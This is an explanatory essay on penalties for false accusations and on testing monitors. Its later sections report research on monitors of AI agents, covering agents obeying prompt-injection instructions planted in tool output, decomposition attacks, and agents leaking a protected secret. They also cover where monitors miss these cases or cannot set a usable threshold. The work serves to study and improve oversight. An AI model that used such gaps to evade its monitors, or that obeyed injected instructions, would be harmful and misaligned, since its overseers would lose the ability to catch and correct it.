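A liar knows that the accused is innocent, so a penalty can deter the lie without losing any useful information. But it is hard to prove what the accuser knew. Michigan's fraud investigators faced the same problem when they had evidence of a discrepancy but not of intent.

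An honest witness may have misread a document or seen only part of an event. A moderate penalty can help by giving the witness a reason to check again before reporting. As with a monitor, the larger the penalty, the more certain the witness should be before reporting.

A witness who saw the violation but has no proof gains nothing from checking again, so a penalty can only make this witness less willing to speak.

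### How a penalty silences a truthful witness

An institution that penalises every report it does not uphold treats all three accusers alike. Suppose a truthful witness's report succeeds with probability s. The witness gains B if it succeeds, loses L if it fails, and gets nothing by staying silent. The witness therefore speaks only when

sB > (1 − s)L

Dividing by 1 − s gives the largest penalty the witness will risk, which is sB ÷ (1 − s).

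| Chance that a true report succeeds | Largest penalty a truthful witness will risk, if B = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

At s = 0.3, a penalty of less than half the gain is enough to silence a true accusation. The witness may be certain that the accused is guilty, but the decision to report depends on whether the institution will agree. The penalty therefore deters true reports mainly where proof is scarce, which is where the institution may have no other source of information. Retaliation also counts towards L. A witness who expects to lose 0.43 through hostile colleagues will stay silent even without an official penalty.

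The penalty can still be useful if lies succeed less often than true reports. Suppose a lie succeeds 5% of the time and the liar also gains 1. A penalty between 0.053 and 0.43 then deters the liar but leaves the truthful witness willing to speak. But a liar who wants to remove a rival may gain 10. Deterring that liar takes a penalty above 0.53, which also silences the truthful witness.

A better rule penalises only reports that investigators can show to be false. Suppose they correctly identify half of all lies but wrongly judge 2% of true reports to be false. A truthful witness then speaks if the expected gain of 0.3 exceeds the expected penalty of 0.02L, which holds for any penalty below 15. A liar who gains 10 from a successful lie has an expected gain of 0.5 and an expected penalty of 0.5L, so any penalty above 1 deters the lie. Under this rule, most true reports that fail go unpunished.

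*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how far a designer can protect truthful people. In its example, students report their own scores on a home exam, and a teacher can retest some of them. One of its rules could give every student at least 50 points, except that anyone whose retest does not match the report gets zero. A student who reports 80 would be retested with a probability of 37.5%. Truthful students never lose anything under this rule, and a weak student who falsely reports 80 expects 0.625 × 80, or 50 points, which is no more than an honest report would bring.

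That guarantee depends on a retest that always reveals a student's true level. If a good student can do badly on the retest, the same rule will sometimes give an honest student zero, and Meir and colleagues found the problem much harder in this case. Investigations of accusations are usually unreliable in the same way, because they can fail to confirm something that really happened.

Penalties also affect people who have not yet reported anything. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's health service, argues that each time staff see a whistleblower punished, they think management is more likely to reject reports regardless of their content. They then become less willing to report or to support a colleague who does. If this is right, the number of accusers an institution has punished understates the number of people it has silenced.

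### Accusers who want company

So far s has been a fixed number, but a report's chance of success often depends on whether someone else also comes forward. Pei and Strulovici modelled this dependence in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019). A manager can abuse one, both or neither of two subordinates. Each subordinate knows only whether the manager abused them personally, and may privately like the manager or hold a grudge. The two decide at the same time whether to accuse the manager. A judge, who has no other evidence, convicts if the manager is likely enough to have abused at least one of them. If the judge acquits, the manager retaliates against anyone who made an accusation.

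With only one subordinate, a heavy punishment works well. It deters abuse even when convictions are rare. Rare convictions make accusing risky, so only people with strong motives accuse, and victims have an extra motive. Suppose that grudges follow a normal distribution and that being abused has the same effect as a grudge one standard deviation stronger. If 16% of victims would accuse, so would 2.3% of non-victims, and an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 7. If the risk rises until only 0.13% of victims would accuse, the likelihood ratio rises to about 43. As the punishment grows without limit, accusations become almost perfectly informative and abuse almost disappears.

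With two subordinates, the same increase in punishment has the opposite effect:

1. The judge convicts only if both subordinates accuse. If one accusation could be enough, a manager facing a huge punishment would never abuse anyone. But then accusations could come only from grudges, and the judge would have no reason to convict.
2. The manager abuses at most one subordinate, because a second victim would make a second accusation much more likely.
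3. A victim can therefore infer that the other subordinate is not a victim and will probably stay silent. Accusing alone means retaliation without a conviction.
4. A subordinate whom the manager has not abused thinks it more likely that the other one is a victim and will accuse. A false accusation then has a better chance of success.

Victims become more reluctant to accuse relative to everyone else, so an accusation is weaker evidence of guilt. As the punishment grows, the likelihood ratio of even two accusations together falls towards 1.

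The inspection-game formula gives the effect on abuse: violation rate = r ÷ (r + likelihood ratio). If the judge needs a 90% probability of guilt, r is 9. When two accusations have a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability that the manager abuses someone is about 8%. It rises to 75% at a ratio of 3, and approaches 90%, the judge's threshold, as the ratio approaches 1. Abuse has to be this common for such weak evidence to convince the judge.

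In the model, both subordinates decide at the same time, so neither waits for the other to accuse, but each wants to speak only if the other does. (Pei and Strulovici refer readers to work by Lee and Suen on why victims delay.) Subordinates accuse more often when there are two of them than when there is one, so the problem is not a shortage of reports, but more of the accusations are false. With more than two, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse, and abuse becomes more likely still.

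### Remedies, and the assumptions behind them

Pei and Strulovici's first remedy is to lower the punishment. When the punishment is in an intermediate range, one accusation can lead to a conviction, and the manager abuses either both subordinates or neither. A victim can then expect the other subordinate to be a victim too, so the wish not to accuse alone encourages true reports. If retaliation is severe enough, abuse can become very rare, but managers who do offend have more victims.

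Another remedy is to fully compensate anyone who accuses alone for the loss from retaliation. A subordinate then no longer needs another to accuse too, and accusations become informative again. But the money has to come from outside, and the manager could arrange a fake accusation with the subordinates and share the payment. The money could instead come from a subordinate who stayed silent while the other accused, but this works poorly because it gives subordinates a new reason to copy each other. Penalising failed accusations does the opposite of compensating lone accusers, since it increases the loss from accusing alone.

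*SeCritMass* (2024) proposes a way to protect lone accusers. Victims sign an encrypted petition and attach their testimony, which the authorities can read only if enough others sign. In Pei and Strulovici's model, this would give subordinates the same incentives as the payment, without the expense, because a lone accusation would stay hidden and bring no retaliation. But if a person really is the only victim, the authorities would never read their testimony.

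The remaining remedy is for the judge to assess each charge separately. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) gives the example of a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two independent charges, and so 96% likely to have committed at least one offence. A judge who requires 90% certainty would convict on the combined probability but acquit on each charge separately. Under separate judgement, an offender who spares a second victim no longer makes the first one less credible, although the rule seems to waste evidence. In the 2019 model, heavy punishment combined with this rule makes abuse almost disappear. However, the judge has to commit to the rule, and may find it hard to acquit someone who is almost certainly guilty of something.

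The 2021 paper's results are less optimistic. It finds the rule that minimises offences while capping the share of convictions that are wrongful. If false accusations are tempting or the cap is strict, the best rule is to convict only when both witnesses accuse. With a very heavy punishment, that rule still leaves about 0.9 offences per potential offender, out of a possible two, under a cap of 10%, and about 0.8 under a cap of 20%. If false accusations are less tempting and the cap is looser, the chance of conviction should rise in proportion to the number of accusations.

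These results assume that the judge has no physical evidence, that retaliation is worse after an acquittal, and that the punishment is very large compared with the benefit of an offence. Most importantly, they assume that the typical offender weighs the consequences and holds back. Pei and Strulovici show that the result survives if a few managers are serial abusers, but not if many are. Where serial abuse is common, one victim is good evidence that there are others, and accusations support each other, as common sense suggests. They cite a 2016 survey in which 21% of women and 8.7% of men in American federal jobs had experienced some form of sexual harassment, although few brought charges. The survey shows that much abuse goes unreported, but it does not test whether severe punishments make accusations less credible.

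### When silence is the greater risk

Banks face the opposite incentive when they monitor for money laundering, because they can be punished for failing to report it but not for reporting a lawful customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the fines for failing to report are too large. American banks must report activity they find suspicious, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If the government later prosecutes a transfer that a bank did not report, it fines the bank.

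A bank reports a transfer when the expected fine for not reporting it is greater than the cost of filing:

probability of laundering × chance that the government discovers it × fine > filing cost

To illustrate the model, suppose 1% of transfers are laundering, and the bank's checks mark 90% of these and 10% of lawful transfers as suspicious. A suspicious transfer then has an 8.3% probability of being laundering, and any other transfer about 0.11%. Suppose also that the government discovers a tenth of the laundering that banks fail to report, and that a check costs the bank $10 and a report $100.

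| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does | Reports per 100,000 transfers | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $23,000 | Checks and reports nothing | 0 | – |
| $23,000 to $892,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports everything | 100,000 | 1% |

In the last row the reports contain no information, because the government could have made the same list without the bank. Takáts calls this crying wolf. As the fine rises, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to their level with no fine. The public is then worse off than with no fine, because the banks have spent money on useless reports.

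His model also implies that the fine for staying silent should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and unless the fine falls, banks will start reporting everything.

Sometimes no fine, whatever its size, will make a bank choose its reports carefully. If filing a report cost only $1 in the example, a bank would check nothing until the fine reached about $11,000 and then report everything, because that would be cheaper than choosing carefully. Takáts proposes charging a fee for each report. A $99 fee would bring the cost back to $100 and restore the result in the middle row of the table. He argues that each report makes the others less useful by competing for attention, and that the fee makes banks take this into account. The government could return the fees to the industry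 as a whole without weakening the incentive.

The fee applies to correct reports as well as wrong ones, because nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a transfer looked to the bank. This is tolerable for a bank, which still has a reason to report because it can be fined for not reporting. An ordinary witness faces no such fine, so the same fee could deter them from reporting at all.

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States, where total fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports banks filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although the estimated volume of laundering was roughly stable. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the agency that receives the reports, complained that institutions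 were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence that the fines caused it. It covers only a few years, during which the terrorist attacks of 2001 changed what investigators worked on. FinCEN itself did not begin fining institutions for failing to report until 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, so any earlier effect would have to come from other penalties. FinCEN's complaint is more direct evidence of defensive reporting, but it does not show how many useful cases investigators lost.

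Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found less reason for concern when they compared Italian banks' reporting before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which predicts useful extra reports when penalties start from a low level. It also shows that pressure to report can help, and that a rising number of reports is not enough to conclude that banks are crying wolf. According to dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, concern about useless reports has led regulators in America and Europe to replace fixed reporting rules with a risk-based approach.

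### Why a penalty can stop the monitor from looking

Both models concern what people do with suspicions they already have, but a monitor usually has to work to form any. Suppose a monitor of 10,000 agents earns $100 for each correct flag and loses $10 for each false accusation. At a base rate of 1%, the best cutoff is 2.15, and the monitor earns an average of 28 cents per agent. If examining an agent takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the monitor gains by doing the work.

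Raising the deduction to $20 reduces the monitor's earnings to 19 cents per agent, even at the new best cutoff. The monitor now does better by not examining or flagging anyone. The designer would see false accusations fall to zero and might conclude that the monitor had become more careful.

Success can have the same effect, because if violators became ten times rarer, even perfect detection would earn only 10 cents per agent. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) discusses this problem for blockchains, shared digital records that many independent computers maintain. Some participants submit results with proofs, which others, called verifiers, are supposed to check. As in the inspection game, checking is wasted effort once nobody cheats, so verifiers approve everything unread and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Researchers call this the Verifier's Dilemma.

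Penalising verifiers for approving invalid proofs gives them no reason to check if they expect every proof to be valid. Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of rewards and penalties can make it stable for everyone to be honest all the time if checking is costly, honest proofs always pass, and verifiers can only pass or fail a proof. Larger penalties can make cheating rarer, but cannot eliminate it.

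### Payments, planted violations and deposits

Paying more for each discovery when violations are rare can keep a monitor working. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) presents such a scheme for systems in which many independent programs interact. In its example, agents pay one token to post on a website and earn tokens by checking other agents' posts. A checker earns nothing for a good post and 1 ÷ b tokens for a bad one, where b is the share of posts that are bad. If b is 2%, a discovery earns 50 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for the checker to post once. If agents break the rules only by accident, the scheme can catch every bad post.

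If agents break the rules deliberately, perfect enforcement is again impossible, so Alechina and colleagues aim for a small violation rate instead. Suppose a bad post is worth twice as much to its poster as a good one. Posters are indifferent between the two when the site checks half of all posts. The designer announces a target, such as 2% bad posts, and adjusts the checking rate. If 4% are bad, the site checks 75% of posts, which makes violations unprofitable. If only 1% are bad, it checks none until violations become more common. The designer tolerates some violations because the checkers would otherwise earn nothing and stop volunteering.

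The scheme has no penalty for false accusations because it assumes that anyone can confirm a violation almost instantly. If that assumption is wrong, having no penalty could be dangerous, because a checker who earns 50 tokens for each accepted accusation and loses nothing when one fails has an incentive to accuse everyone.

The designer can keep monitors alert without letting real violations through by adding fake violations to the cases and paying monitors to find them. When violators in the running example become ten times rarer, planting enough fakes to bring the rate back to 1% restores the 28 cents per agent. Monitors must not be able to tell the fakes from real cases, or they will look only for the fakes.

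The designer also knows the truth about the planted cases, which avoids the problem of true reports that nobody can prove. If the designer plants innocent cases, any flag on one of them is certainly false. The designer can then penalise only those flags, so a monitor loses nothing for a true accusation elsewhere that nobody can prove. Planting only violations would be a mistake, because a monitor could find them all by flagging everyone.

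Someone trustworthy has to plant the cases and keep them secret, which is difficult in a system with no central authority. Zhao and colleagues add that planted cases work against lazy verifiers but not necessarily against malicious ones, whose reports on other cases may take a lot of work to check. They therefore combine planted cases with payments that depend on how well verifiers' reports agree. A verifier who expects the others to be honest does best by checking and reporting honestly, and cannot profit by guessing. The guarantee is weaker if many verifiers collude.

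Under a deposit scheme, an accuser pays a sum before challenging a result, gets it back with a reward if the challenge succeeds, and forfeits it otherwise. Blockchain systems such as Ethereum already impose a similar penalty, called slashing, on verifiers found to be dishonest. Deposits are useful where agents can leave and return under another name, because fines may then be impossible to collect, according to Alechina and colleagues.

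A deposit affects the accuser's decision in the same way as the penalty L. If the dispute is about a calculation that anyone can repeat, a true challenge might succeed 99% of the time, and a truthful challenger would risk a deposit of up to 99 times the reward. If the dispute depends on one person's word and true reports succeed 30% of the time, the limit is again 0.43 times the reward. A deposit also excludes people who cannot raise the money, however strong their evidence.

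### Repeated unfounded notices in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people report illegal content. Under Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices, and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must decide each case individually. The same article requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

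The word "manifestly" protects people whose reports are plausible but unproven, because a notice can fail without being obviously baseless. It also means the platform does not have to prove that the person lied. The frequency requirement and the warning protect people who make occasional mistakes.

Suppose a platform judges 2% of an honest person's notices to be manifestly unfounded, and 50% of a malicious person's, and suspends anyone with at least five such notices out of 20. If the judgements are independent, the honest person has about a 0.004% chance of suspension and the malicious person about a 99% chance. But an honest organisation that sends 1,000 notices would have about 20 judged unfounded. The platform should therefore consider the share of unfounded notices as well as the number, or it would suspend one of its most useful reporters.

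Suspension is milder than a fine, but while it lasts, the platform also ignores any true notices from that person. Illegal content that only they would have reported stays online.

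## Testing a monitor at the threshold it will use

A finished monitor makes its decisions at one threshold, so its designer needs to know how it performs at that threshold. The designer first decides what a flag will trigger, because this determines what counts as one case. If a flag sends a single action to a reviewer, the case is an action. If a flag shuts an agent down, the case is everything the agent does in a session. The response also determines the false-alarm budget, for example through a break-even calculation. The test then has five steps:

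1. Collect innocent cases that the monitor has not trained on, and set the threshold so that false alarms stay within the budget.
2. Freeze the threshold.
3. Run the monitor on new cases, measure recall on the violators and check the false-positive rate on the innocents.
4. Recompute precision for the base rate expected in use.
5. Repeat the measurements for separate groups, and at intervals after the monitor goes into use.

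A designer who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results of step 3 needs new data, because the adjusted threshold is likely to fit the old cases better than it would fit new ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this effect on monitors that watch AI agents. They scored each monitor by how often its first flag on a harmful run came at the right time. For one model's monitors and one type of attack, choosing the threshold on separate data lowered this score by about 12 percentage points on average.

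### Why AUROC can choose the wrong monitor

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A designer who allows a false-positive rate of at most 1% will use only the first hundredth of that range, which can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. The other 99% can therefore determine which monitor has the higher AUROC.

Suppose we compare the monitor of 10,000 agents with another that identifies 40% of violators with certainty but cannot distinguish the other 60% from innocent agents.

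| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a 0.1% budget | At a 1% budget | At a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.92 | 14% | 37% | 76% |
| Rival | 0.70 | 40% | 41% | 46% |

The original monitor has a much higher AUROC and is the better choice for budgets above about 1.3%. At a budget of 0.1%, however, the rival catches almost three times as many violators.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar reversal in a real monitor. Training the monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a 10% budget, however, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A monitor can therefore improve at the threshold it will use while its AUROC falls. The result doesn't establish that this training method is generally better, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version of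 the method for a 5% budget lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

### Activation monitors at a fixed budget

Gao's main study tested activation monitors, small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. They need little compute and can raise an alarm before the model acts. Gao compared them with monitors that used only visible information and with joint monitors that used both. Gao set the thresholds on separate negative cases, where the monitor should stay silent, allowing false alarm rates of 5% and 10%. Gao decided beforehand that a useful monitor should have a recall of at least 80% at both rates.

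The table gives the results for the joint monitors.

| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | False alarms and recall at a 5% budget | False alarms and recall at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes request | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| A request the model will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| An agent about to obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
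| An agent about to fail a task on a website | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

None met the 80% requirement. Adding activations still helped in some settings, such as high-stakes requests at the 5% budget, where recall rose from 38% to 64%. Gao concludes that a good AUROC is not enough to show that a monitor's alarms are usable, but does not conclude that activation monitors don't work.

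The planted instructions came from AgentDojo, a test in which a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. Another activation monitor for this setting had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The AUROC describes single attempts, while each case groups ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on a safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the whole case. A designer who will act on whole cases can't rely on an AUROC for single attempts. The test also had fewer than the 40 positive cases that Gao had set as a minimum.

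The test on refusals shows how hard it can be to keep test data separate from training data. Of its 969 requests, 207 also appeared in the official training set. With those requests removed, the joint monitor's recall was 71% at the 5% budget and 77% at the 10% budget, so the overlap did not explain the result.

### How many innocent cases are enough

If a threshold flags five of 100 innocent cases, its true false-positive rate has roughly an even chance of exceeding 5%, because those 100 cases may have had unusually low scores. Gao's rule leaves a margin so that the designer can be 95% confident of staying within the false-positive budget. With 100 innocent cases, it allows one above the threshold for a 5% budget and four for a 10% budget. A larger sample needs a smaller margin. With 372 cases, the rule allows 11, or 3%, for a 5% budget.

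Below a certain sample size, even a threshold that flags none of the innocent cases does not give enough confidence. If the true false-positive rate is a, the chance that n independent innocent cases produce no alarm is (1 − a)^n. For this chance to be no more than 5%, n must be at least

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − a)

| False-positive rate to rule out | Innocent cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
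| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Gao's website test had only 23 innocent cases for setting the threshold, too few for either budget. The monitor therefore could not raise any alarms, and Gao did not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

A designer who sees no false alarms in 3,000 independent innocent cases can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 0.1%. Reporting the rate as zero would be a mistake. One false alarm in the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. Even a rate of 0.1% can be too high when violators are rare, as in Axelsson's intrusion example.

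The calculation assumes that cases are independent. If 3,000 actions come from 100 sessions, and a session that triggers one false alarm tends to trigger many, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 3,000. Finding no false alarms in 100 independent sessions only rules out false-positive rates above about 3% per session.

### Scores with too few values

Most of the monitors Pramod and colleagues tested are language models that read an agent's run and rate how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless separately. In a prompt injection attack, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. The innocent runs for prompt injection are those in which the agent sees the instruction and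 refuses it.

One monitor judged whether the tasks in the conversation were harmful when taken together. It gave its highest score to 63% of the innocent injection runs. A threshold at that score flags all of these runs, and a higher threshold flags nothing. The designer must therefore accept either a false-positive rate of at least 63% or a monitor that flags nothing. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum rate the saturation floor. Another monitor had a floor of 86%.

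Flagging a random subset of the top-scoring runs would bring the false-positive rate below the floor but lose most of the recall. To cut the rate from 63% to 10%, the monitor would have to leave about five in six of those runs unflagged. Its recall would then be at most 16%, even if every harmful run had the top score.

The first monitor caught 96% of harmful runs in decomposition attacks within the 10% budget. With injections, however, it reacted to the malicious text whether or not the agent obeyed it. When Pramod and colleagues had the monitor rate the agent's current action instead, it caught 99.7% of harmful injection runs within the budget.

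A monitor can also rank cases well and still have no usable threshold. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether an agent's run would fail, given the start of the run. Their main monitor gives finely graded risk scores. They also trained automata, simpler models that move between a limited number of states as the run proceeds and assign each state a fixed risk. In one comparison, they trained 48 automata and set each one's threshold for a nominal false-alarm budget of 10%. On the test runs, 25 of the 48 never raised an alert, including all 12 trained on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.

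Ties caused the silence, because too many successful runs reached the riskiest state. The threshold had to exclude that state, and every other state had a lower risk, so no state could trigger an alarm. Huang and colleagues give the numbers for another group of automata on the same tasks, all of which were also silent. They set the thresholds using 136 successful runs and allowed at most 12 to exceed the threshold, but between 15 and 62 had reached the riskiest state. These automata still scored 90% to 97% as high as the main monitor at ranking risky moments in a run, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

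The main monitor did raise alarms, but it sometimes exceeded its nominal false-alarm budget. On customer-service tasks it raised false alarms on 10.8% to 13.1% of successful runs on average, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. On WebArena the range was 7.2% to 9.1%. A tester should therefore report the false-positive rate on new data as well as the budget. Recall should always appear next to that rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero.

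### A threshold for each action or each episode

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied an AI agent that held a secret, such as an access token, and had been told never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first sometimes shared it. Before each reply or tool call, an activation monitor estimated whether the first agent was about to leak the secret. Raghav set the monitor's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent did not ask for the secret, and then tested the monitor on new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B.

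At this threshold the monitor caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never leaked. But a typical non-leaking episode had 23 calls, and 59% of these episodes contained at least one flag. If the errors had been independent, about 69% would have. The threshold might suit a quick check of each reply, but shutting the agent down at the first flag would stop most agents that would never have leaked anything.

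Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty non-leaking episodes.

| Threshold | Leaks caught | Non-leaking episodes with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | 82% | 59% |
| Per episode | 26% | About 5% |

The 26% is 10 of 38 episodes, so the true figure could be from about 13% to 43%. It may also be too optimistic, because Raghav chose the strict threshold using the test episodes, to illustrate the trade-off. When Raghav set the threshold using the monitor's training episodes, the monitor flagged 29% of non-leaking test episodes, almost six times the intended rate. A monitor usually separates its training cases better than new ones, so a threshold that looks strict in training can be too lenient in use.

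Requiring a second monitor to agree did not help. The best combination caught nine leaks, one fewer than the activation monitor alone with the same limit on stopped episodes. Both monitors used the same input, and at such strict thresholds the second monitor missed most leaks. Raghav suggests using the lenient threshold to send replies to a reviewer with different information, and a strict one to stop the agent.

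Whole-episode scoring can also credit flags that come at the wrong time. One simple method that Huang and colleagues tested caught every failing run in three of their four sets of tasks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it raised the alert. In Pramod and colleagues' decomposition attacks, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of harmful runs at the 10% budget, but their first flag came after the agent's first harmful step and before the harm was complete in only 14% to 50% of runs. Most of the mistimed flags were too early, and many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. If a flag brings a penalty, an early flag penalises an agent for something it has not yet done, so the tester should count early flags separately from timely ones.

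### Innocent cases that look suspicious

A monitor whose threshold was set on ordinary innocent cases can wrongly flag many innocent cases that resemble violations. Pramod and colleagues tested this by copying harmful runs up to the first harmful step and then having the agent refuse. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals, although their thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary innocent runs.

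Raghav's monitor had a similar weakness. When an agent disclosed the protected value immediately after reading it, the monitor flagged 97% to 100% of the disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. At other times it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. It was therefore detecting disclosure more than rule-breaking. A designer who tested it only on agents that disclosed nothing would not find out how often it flags agents that are allowed to share.

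Innocent agents whose lawful work looks suspicious can be too rare to affect the overall false-positive rate much. Suppose they make up 1% of innocent agents, and a monitor flags 40% of them and 1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is then 1.4%, but this small group receives 29% of the false accusations.

The same can happen to users of a particular tool or speakers of a particular language. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitor that used only visible information flagged 2 of 75 innocent cases (2.7%) at the 5% budget. Both involved the messaging program Slack, which was used in only 14 of the innocent cases, so the rate for Slack was 14%. With so few cases, the true rate for Slack could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

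A designer who promises every group a false-positive rate below 1% needs to test at least 299 innocent cases from each group, with no false alarms, to have 95% confidence about any one group. To have 95% confidence about ten groups at once, the designer needs 528 cases per group by the Bonferroni method, again with no false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the false-positive rates, but a flag will usually still be less likely to be correct in groups where violations are rarer.

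### From benchmark precision to precision in use

Benchmarks contain many violations because testers need them to measure recall. In Pramod and colleagues' main set of decomposition runs, 582 of 1,165 were harmful. The best monitor that judged the agent's current action caught 94% of harmful runs at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. If the rate is exactly 10%, the formula for precision from recall, false-positive rate and innocents per violator gives these results:

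| Base rate | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 51% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Because F1 depends on the base rate in this way, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-alarm budget instead.

A benchmark can understate the share of a monitor's alarms that will be false in use if unsafe runs are rarer there. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from several agent-safety monitors were on safe runs. If half the runs in a benchmark are unsafe and 40% of a monitor's alarms are false, the false share rises to about 98.5% when only 1% of runs are unsafe.

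A designer can also work backwards from the precision that the response needs:

highest false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × innocents per violator)

For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with 94% recall could flag no more than about 0.094% of innocent runs. Confirming such a low rate would take about 3,200 independent innocent runs without a false alarm. A stricter threshold would also lower recall, so the designer has to repeat the calculation with the new recall until the recall used in the calculation matches the recall measured at the threshold.

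Designers seldom know the base rate exactly, so it is better to calculate precision for a range of plausible values. They should also use the base rate expected once the monitor is running, since deterrence makes violations rarer and lowers precision.

### When the cases change

A threshold's expected false-positive rate holds only while new innocent cases resemble those used to set it. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the activation monitor's threshold was set for a 10% false-positive budget, with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 8.9%. The monitor then flagged 14 of 75 innocent test cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that if both sets of cases had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%. The test used different user tasks from those used to set the threshold, which may explain the higher rate.

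A designer can watch for such changes by regularly running the monitor on a new sample of cases known to be innocent. With a 1% false-positive rate and 1,000 such cases a month, the monitor should raise about ten false alarms a month. The chance of 20 or more is about 0.35%, so a count that high is a good reason to reset the threshold. The total number of flags is a poor substitute for this check, because it also rises when violations become more common.

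Recall needs its own check because, if violators learn to look innocent, the monitor catches fewer of them while its false-positive rate stays the same. Regular staged violations can reveal this drop if the designer updates them to match what violators are doing.

### Estimating misses when people review only flags

Most institutions investigate only flagged cases. These investigations show how many flags are correct, but not how many violators the monitor missed. To estimate recall, the designer also has to send a random sample of unflagged cases for review.

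With the cutoff at 2, the monitor of 10,000 agents flags 275 agents, of whom 50 are violators, and misses another 50 among the 9,725 it doesn't flag. Suppose reviewers examine 500 unflagged agents at random and find three violators. The best estimate is 3 ÷ 500 × 9,725, or about 58 missed violators, which puts recall at 46%. But with only three found, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 12 to 171, and recall anywhere from 23% to 81%. The reviewers also had about an 8% chance of finding no violators, which could have led the designer to think the monitor missed almost nobody.

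Sampling more heavily just below the cutoff helps a little. In the example, 34 of the 50 missed violators are among the 1,379 agents with scores between 1 and 2. If 200 of the 500 reviews go to this group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 30 to 25. The designer must then estimate the misses in each group separately and add them. The other 300 reviews are still necessary, because the monitor is worst at recognising violators with very low scores.

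Reviewing only one side of the threshold also distorts the data that designers use to improve a monitor. Yan and colleagues point out that the safe runs people have verified are often ones the monitor passed. These runs are a poor guide to what false alarms look like, because false alarms are safe runs that the monitor flagged. They also can't be used to check the current threshold, since they all fall below it and the measured false-positive rate would always be zero.

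Yan and colleagues developed a method that uses such verified runs to put likely false alarms first in the review queue, after correcting for some of this difference. When reviewers had time for only 5% of the alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method of its kind. This can clear innocent agents sooner, but the alarms reviewed first are no longer a random sample. Precision measured on them would be too low, so reviewers should still check some alarms chosen at random.
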